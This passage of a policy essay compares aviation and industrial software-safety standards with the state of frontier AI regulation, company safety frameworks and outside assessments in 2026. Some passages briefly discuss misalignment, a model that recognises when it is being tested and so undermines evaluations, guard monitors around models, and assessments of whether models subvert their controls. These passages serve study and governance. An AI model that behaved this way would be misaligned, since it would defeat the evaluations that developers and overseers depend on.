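| Sensors reporting weight | Total with bias −1.5 | Result | Total with bias −0.5 | Result |
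|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | On the ground | 1.5 | On the ground |
| Only one | −0.5 | In the air | 0.5 | On the ground |
| Neither | −1.5 | In the air | −0.5 | In the air |

With a bias of −1.5 the neuron fires only when both sensors are on, and with −0.5 it fires when either is on. The source code is the same in both cases. It contains one decision with one condition, so two tests (both sensors on, both off) achieve full MC/DC, and both versions pass them. If a programmer had written "A and B" by hand, MC/DC would have required tests with only one sensor on, and those would have exposed a mistaken "or".

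Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that even in a larger network, a single test can produce 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Coverage analysis is also meant to find code that no requirement calls for, but unwanted behaviour in a network does not come from a separate piece of code.

IEC 61508's technique tables have a similar weakness. A team could apply a coding standard and static analysis to the short program that runs a neural network and learn almost nothing about whether the weights are right.

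### What IEC 61508 advises against

In *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, Sovrano and Masetti (2022) report that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. They explain that AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. They conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in much critical infrastructure.

According to Becker and colleagues, the entry is about AI used for error correction, and the table is neutral on it at SIL 1. The entry therefore doesn't cover, for example, a network that detects a person standing too close to a robot. Another part of the same edition describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults. "Not recommended" also isn't a ban, since the assessor can agree to an exception.

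Still, Sovrano and Masetti are probably right about the practical effect. Becker and colleagues found that IEC 61508 did not consider the specifics of AI systems, let alone learning ones, so a developer would have to justify a network under rules that assume a hand-written program. Sovrano and Masetti think this is a drawback, and list uses that the standard discourages, such as diagnosing faults in chemical plants and controlling the heaters on railway switches. They expected the EU's AI Act to lead to a harmonised or replaced IEC 61508 by 2024, but the 2010 text is still in force.

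A joint committee of ISO and IEC took up the subject separately. It was already working on a technical report in 2021 and published it in January 2024 as TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) covers three situations:

- AI carries out part of the safety function itself.
- AI controls the equipment, and a conventional safety function protects people from it.
- Engineers use AI to design and develop a safety function.

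The second option is the closest to established practice. A plant can let a learned program optimise a reactor if a separate trip system, built in the usual way, shuts the reactor down when the pressure gets too high. This works only when engineers can define the danger in simple terms. There is no such easy backup for a camera that has to recognise people.

TR 5469 is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so nobody can comply with it. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to have requirements. ISO/IEC registered the part containing them in May 2024, and comments on a draft of another part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning, so its stated scope includes general-purpose models. TS 22440 will be a technical specification, which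 needs a narrower consensus than a full standard.

The third edition of IEC 61508 leaves most of the subject to such documents. In its summary of Part 1, IEC calls AI a "software technology class" and says the edition clarifies how AI fits the standard's scope. Part 1 sets related requirements only for the hazard and risk analysis, where the clauses cited in the summary deal with human factors and security, and refers readers to outside guidance for the rest. Part 3 has a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems, but IEC's list of changes does not connect it with machine learning.

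### Seven years on an aviation standard

SAE and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in June 2019, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*. The committee's remit, as given in EUROCAE's *WG-114*, called for a statement of concerns within six months. The committee published it in April 2021, after 22 months.

The standard itself, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, has also run late. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee has since moved its publication target from June 2026 to the third quarter, and then to 31 December. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the standard was still a draft on 2 October. By contrast, the committee behind DO-178C finished that standard and six accompanying documents in under seven years.

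The delay is more striking because the first issue covers so little. It applies only to models trained by supervised learning (from examples labelled with the right answer) and then frozen so that they cannot change in service. Developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis calls for a software level above C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

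This limit keeps learned software out of an airliner's most critical functions, but it is weaker for light aircraft. According to EUROCAE's annual report, a failure with catastrophic consequences may require only level C in many small aeroplanes.

Within its scope, ED-324 adds work between the system requirements and DO-178C. Developers first define the conditions in which the model must work and the data needed to represent them. They then collect and label the data, split it into sets for training, validation and testing, and train the model. They verify both the data and the trained model. Next they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than the machine used to train it, and check that it still performs as well. DO-178C continues to apply to the code that runs the model.

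The committee uses the word "correct" in an unusual way. Its slides state that a deployed model is software and is therefore either correct or incorrect. Butler and Finelli viewed ordinary programs the same way. But the slides also equate safety in machine learning with performance at accepted error thresholds. A model that meets a 99% accuracy threshold is "correct" in this sense, even though it can get one case in a hundred wrong. That error rate can be acceptable for a function at level C or D if the surrounding system tolerates the errors.

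The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) objected that the standards work dealt with accidental errors and ignored deliberate attacks, and called it imperative to include security in the first issue. The committee approved a security subgroup in July 2025, but that group is writing a separate report. This arrangement resembles the compromise over cybersecurity in IEC 61508.

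### What EASA and the FAA ask for

EASA started with general guidance, publishing a roadmap in 2020 and its first concept paper on machine learning in 2021. It grades AI by how much a human hands over to it, from assistance (level 1) through cooperation (level 2) to advanced automation (level 3). These levels are separate from software levels A to E. EASA announced that it would initially accept only supervised learning, and only where no learned component needed software level A or B.

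In one of its objectives, EASA asks applicants to quantify how well a model will perform on inputs it has never seen. The simplest method is failure-free testing. If a model makes no mistakes on 4,600 independent test images, the applicant can be 99% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000, provided the images represent what the aircraft will meet. But a camera system that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 36 errors an hour. Combining many images reduces the effect, but successive images are so alike that the model may get all of them wrong. This helps explain why nobody has agreed on a method for level A.

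EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning at AI levels 1 and 2. Generative AI is to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

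EASA released its latest concept paper for comment in June 2026. The additions include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). An unsigned commentary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft also allows large language models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. According to the commentary, EASA considers only AI built for a specific job in a defined context, and regards artificial general intelligence as beyond what anyone can currently certify. An applicant might therefore get a language model approved for one defined task, but not for whatever a pilot asks of it.

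The FAA started with individual products. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, in which the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. It described the network, the training data and the test results in a white paper, and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance through an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the network received no relief from the usual assurance requirements. The agreement is evidence that regulators can accept learned software, although level D is the lowest level with any objectives.

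EASA mainly fears that ED-324 will arrive too late to support the new European rules. The FAA objects that it emphasises how developers work more than how the finished model performs. The FAA wants evidence about the model itself, including its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data covers all valid inputs.

The FAA's objection is surprising given the history of DO-178, because for learned software the agency is now asking for something closer to what Martyn Thomas wanted from DO-178C, which was more evidence about the delivered system. Measuring the finished product is more realistic at levels C and D, where the reliability targets are lower. A good development process is also weaker evidence about a model whose behaviour comes largely from its data.

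### Restriction, delay and a little assurance

The car industry has moved faster. Sovrano and Masetti report that ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, does not mention AI. But in December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, for use alongside the existing standards. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than an international standard.

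| Work | Time taken | Systems covered | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, third edition | About nine years, not yet published | AI mostly left to outside guidance | No specific requirements |
| TR 5469 and TS 22440 | Over five years, second document unfinished | AI in, around or used to develop safety functions | In scope of TS 22440 on paper |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Over seven years, still a draft | Frozen supervised models, up to level C | Effectively excluded |
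| EASA guidance and rules | Six years since the first roadmap, rules still proposed | Mainly assistance and cooperation so far | Language models in a draft, for limited uses |
| FAA roadmap and issue papers | Since about 2022, case by case | A level D network agreed | No general route |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published six years after ISO 26262's second edition | AI in road vehicles | Only as part of a vehicle system |

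Aviation's committee has restricted machine learning, and the functional safety committee has mostly deferred it. A regulator has accepted an agreed assurance method for a real product in at least one low-criticality case. There may be others, since EASA has applied its guidance to several applications, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway overrun alerts as a likely first approval. But EASA (2026), a September summary of the agency's AI work, lists guidance, research and proposed rules, and no approved product.

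The aviation committee left levels A and B blank, but this does not by itself put unassured software into service, because an applicant without an accepted method does not get a certificate. The committee's slowness delays products instead. A gap in IEC 61508 is riskier where no authority has to approve the equipment before it is used, because the company and its assessor have to decide for themselves what is good enough.

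Delaying approval of learned software can also lead to deaths if the software would have prevented accidents. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention its use in detecting obstacles and finding casualties in bad conditions, although their employers would also profit from faster approval. According to the unsigned commentary, EASA's June draft addresses this concern. EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall, but not where a failure could be catastrophic.

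These industries may use general-purpose models as engineering tools sooner than as parts of an aircraft or plant. EASA's September paper applies the usual principle for software tools to AI, so an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

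## Whether the same conditions exist for frontier AI

Few people seem to have studied DO-178B or IEC 61508 with frontier AI in mind. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gathered several dozen case studies of standards to inform work on AI. His public list includes studies of the FAA and of airline safety audits, but neither DO-178 nor IEC 61508 appears on it.

### An authority able to refuse release

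Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law that requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The EU comes closer with its AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 and imposes extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

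The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike an aircraft maker, which must show compliance before it receives a certificate, an AI developer can sell its model until the Commission finds something wrong.

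Developers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission published it in July 2025 after consulting about a thousand participants. Independent experts chaired the drafting, so no company had the blocking power that near-unanimity gave members of the DO-178C committee. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

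The Act lets developers rely on the code until a harmonised standard replaces it, but that standard could take a long time to arrive. The Commission asked JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk uses such as hiring software, not on general-purpose models. The committee missed the original deadline of April 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the standards weren't ready.

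American states mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for such reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of the three laws requires developers to get approval before release.

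SB 53 gives standards committees a chance to influence developers. A developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Similar wording in OSHA's rule on good engineering practice gave the S84 standard its force. California's requirement is weaker because a developer only has to describe its approach, but a good standard would at least make a poor description easier to spot.

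### What happened in Washington in 2026

The federal government has shown that it can stop a release, but it has no published procedure for doing so. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

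If a June account in Lawfare is right, industry had already weakened the plan. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the public. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agrees. FAI, a think tank, had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

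The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but has kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders still do not know which models it covers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

The FAA's power, by contrast, helped DO-178 because companies could read what the agency would accept and a committee could write to that target, but a committee cannot draft a means of compliance for a secret test. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action an arbitrary form of licensing, but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

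The unpredictability could still help bring about a standard, as it did with DO-178B. An AI company that has lost weeks of sales to an unexplained order might prefer a long list of written requirements.

For now the administration relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September six companies signed what Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers independent audits and internal controls, and Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping self-regulation. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

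*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies in the accord will hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. But a signatory that hires a lenient auditor faces neither the regulator's veto nor the daily penalties that BP faced over Texas City.

### Practice that a committee could write down

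SC-167, the committee that wrote DO-178B, could draw on ten years of experience with earlier versions. Frontier AI developers have about three years of experience with safety frameworks, which are company policies that specify which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. It found that each company names a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, sets capability thresholds, tests its models and adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

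The companies are ahead of the standards in some respects. Anthropic and Microsoft run quick early tests that trigger a fuller evaluation if the results look worrying, a step the general standards lack. Meta ties its risk thresholds to three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release. Some frameworks also provide for incident reports and outside testing, which the general standards rarely address.

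The gaps are mostly in the detail. OpenAI and Microsoft call their risk assessments "holistic" without clearly defining the word. Companies mention threat modelling (working out how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe) but rarely publish the results. They often send their evaluations to senior managers for review, but seldom explain what information the managers see or how they compare it with the threshold. A committee could therefore write down the steps fairly easily but would struggle to specify how well a company must carry out each one.

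The practice is also still changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of the company's thresholds since its previous report, one for automating AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold is reasonable when people learn more about a risk, but an aircraft maker cannot revise the rule that links the severity of a failure to the software level.

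### From harm to the level of rigour

Under both DO-178 and IEC 61508, an agreed grade determines how much work engineers have to do.

Frontier frameworks have grades of a sort, but Ziosi and colleagues found that these grades connect only implicitly to severity and likelihood. A threshold usually describes a catastrophe in words, with no estimate of its probability. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories. Some companies use a single threshold for each type of risk, while OpenAI uses two, "high" and "critical". Even within one company, it is unclear whether the fourth level for biological weapons represents the same degree of risk as the fourth level for automated AI research.

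Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazards depend on where people use a system. Engineers can analyse an autopilot because they know the aircraft, the weather and the pilots' training, but a general-purpose model could end up in almost any product. Its developer cannot complete the early steps of safety engineering, including the hazard analysis, without knowing the application. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend working through a set of representative applications in detail, covering both ordinary ones and the worst cases.

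Ordinary uses matter because even rare errors add up at scale. Suppose a model holds a billion conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one out of every ten million. That would be 100 cases a day, though few testers would ever see the error. A committee would have to decide how to weigh those cases against a small chance of a model helping to start an epidemic. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, that is a political judgement as well as a technical one. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety helped to settle how regulators should make such judgements.

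A shared scale could be useful even if it were inaccurate. Engineers still use SILs and ASILs despite the doubts about both. Each frontier AI company currently grades itself on its own scale. An agreed table, even a crude one, would let an outsider challenge a company's grade.

### Methods that can verify the result

Developers cannot trace a frontier model's behaviour back to readable code, so they mostly test it from the outside. They try many inputs and ask people to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming). Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such methods "deliver very low confidence". They add that putting more effort into the same tests would not fix this, because critical systems need different methods from everyday systems.

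They prefer to put a simpler component, a guard, around the model to check what it does, and to assure the guard to a high standard. As of December 2024, none of the company or government frameworks they had examined mentioned this. The usual remedy was to retrain the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

Developers have made some progress since then. Anthropic's August report has sections on monitoring internal use of its models, running them in isolated environments and blocking certain actions. It also presents its case as numbered claims supported by narrower ones, much like the structured arguments that Bloomfield and Rushby advocate.

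One of those claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Two of the four supporting claims are that this kind of misalignment is only "somewhat unlikely", and the other two are that it is "unlikely". Weaker pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion only if they do not share a flaw. A model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine several lines of evidence at once, which Anthropic lists as a limitation.

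METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked some of this work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This last doubt matters most for anyone writing a standard, because a test that a dangerous model would also pass is a poor basis for a requirement.

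The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later, and Anthropic shared extensive private data for it. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An inspector can check with pencil and paper whether a set of tests satisfies MC/DC, whereas even a well-informed outsider and the developer might not agree on whether a model has reached a threshold.

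Capability measurements have a similar weakness. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, the result depended heavily on choices the evaluators made. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published account.

### Assessors inside the companies

Access for outsiders improved in the autumn. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and that the company could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company under protocols covering disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

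The OpenAI projects are short and specific. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

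Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot was much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short, but gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to.

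Designated engineering representatives check avionics software on behalf of a regulator that can refuse a certificate. Frontier AI assessors such as METR and Apollo have no such regulator behind them. If they find something alarming, they can publish it within agreed limits, but they can't make anyone act on it.

### Buyers, insurers and courts

A company that buys access to a frontier model has no equivalent of ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard, to write into its contract. It can ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, but Ziosi and colleagues describe that standard as governing an organisation's overall processes. Such a certificate might show that a developer is well organised without showing much about the model.

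The US government, a very powerful buyer, has resisted a supplier's safeguards. Transformer reports that it has been feuding with Anthropic since the company tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of Claude. The Defense Department then sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Center for American Progress reports that the two sides are still fighting over the label in court. The dispute is about how the military may use a model, not how well the model was tested, but other suppliers may still conclude that they could lose a customer by insisting on safeguards.

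Insurers would have no claims record for the catastrophes that frontier AI frameworks describe, whereas a chemical plant's insurer can learn from decades of claims. They could cover smaller losses and ask for good practice in return, but they too would need a standard to cite.

Courts may act first. The EU's new product liability rules cover software. In the United States, juries could compare a developer's conduct with the framework it published, much as the Toyota jury heard about the car industry's voluntary coding rules.

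In California, a developer that ignores its framework also violates SB 53. This gives the framework some force but encourages the developer to promise less, as a cautious lawyer will advise. An outside standard would help because a developer could not weaken it alone.

### Costs that fall on every rival

All avionics companies bear the costs of DO-178, but the burden on frontier AI companies is uneven. The June export controls kept Anthropic's two models off the market for 19 days, until 1 July, according to Conner, while its rivals kept selling theirs. The White House accord is only morally binding on the six American companies it covers, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not sign it.

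The EU's rules apply the most evenly, since they cover any developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based. New York's RAISE Act applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold spares start-ups a heavy burden, but it could also exempt a small company with a very capable model.

Open-weight models are harder to deal with because their developers publish the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run or alter a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of court rulings leaves the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

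Aviation has no real counterpart to open models, which anyone can download. An airline cannot get an airliner that way, and the authorities could ground an uncertified one. A strict standard that covered only closed models would give some users a reason to switch to open ones. Companies on the committee would certainly raise this objection, which is fair even though some of them would be using it as an excuse.

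### Enough time

The first edition of IEC 61508 took about 15 years. Ziosi and colleagues report that ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC reviews its own every three to twelve. By contrast, the White House reportedly finished a framework for frontier models about two months after ordering it, and the accord's signatories gave themselves 93 days to hire auditors.

Even the reviews can lag behind new models. METR's November review covered models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days before it was published. That is fast for a careful outside assessment, but slow for a field where a developer may release another model in the meantime.

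A different procedure can be faster. The experts who chaired the EU's Code of Practice finished it in about nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025, by consulting widely without requiring consensus. This approach gives up part of what makes a consensus standard attractive to industry. A committee could also put stable duties in the main text and test methods in annexes that it revises every few months. RTCA's supplements to DO-178C follow a similar plan, although they have not been quick.

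### The case for starting now

Optimists do not need every condition to hold. Ziosi and colleagues, writing with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, think the companies' frameworks and the older standards can make up for each other's weaknesses, because the standards supply a tested structure and the frameworks supply measures specific to frontier AI.

Their recommendations would already make a fairly demanding document. A developer would have to justify each threshold and connect it to severity and likelihood. The developer would also have to specify in advance which results would lead it to strengthen safeguards, withhold a model or stop development. It would then record how the evidence led to its decision, including how it handled uncertainty, and assess the risk remaining after safeguards. Most of this requires discipline more than new science, although estimating likelihoods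 would be hard.

Work on standards has also begun. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) introduces one of the people doing it. Gealy, who works for the French nonprofit SaferAI, spent fifteen years testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus. He co-edits the European standard on AI risk management at JTC 21. At the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, he edits a document on benchmarking and red-teaming language models and leads a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Preliminary items come very early in the process, when members explore a subject before national bodies vote on a formal project.

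The optimists have some historical support. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. DO-178 was also undemanding at first, and ISO 26262 became strict without a certification authority behind it. Auditors, buyers and the Illinois legislature's future inspectors could start with a modest standard for frontier AI, and later editions could require more.

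Sceptics can answer that an early standard may do harm by making weak tests an official benchmark, which would give companies less reason to look for better ones. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that companies without a framework will feel pressure to copy existing frameworks instead of thinking the problem through. A developer might red-team a model for the required number of hours, complete every form and still know little about how the model will behave. The elementary methods used for aircraft software work because engineers understand the program they are checking.

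The sceptics can also point out that DO-178 grew stricter with the FAA's authority behind it, and that ISO 26262 adapted an existing standard, IEC 61508. Frontier AI committees would start with much less regulatory backing and earlier work, and a few companies hold most of the knowledge and data the committees need.

Auditors can already check whether a developer keeps records, reports incidents and admits outside assessors, so the optimists have the better argument about those duties. The sceptics have the better argument about verification, because nobody yet knows what would count as proof that a model is safe, even if a committee requires developers to provide it.

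| Condition | Position in December 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority able to refuse release | EU can order changes or withdrawal after release; US has blocked models under unpublished rules | Partly |
| Established practice | About three years of company frameworks with a common outline | Partly |
| Agreed link from harm to rigour | Each company sets its own thresholds, mostly in words | No |
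| Methods that can verify the result | Outside testing gives low confidence; access for assessors is improving | No |
| Buyers, insurers and courts | No frontier standard to name in a contract; courts may use companies' own frameworks | Barely |
| Costs that fall on all rivals | EU rules reach foreign developers; US measures are uneven and open-weight models are hard to control | Partly |
| Enough time | Standards take years, while developers release new models within months | No |
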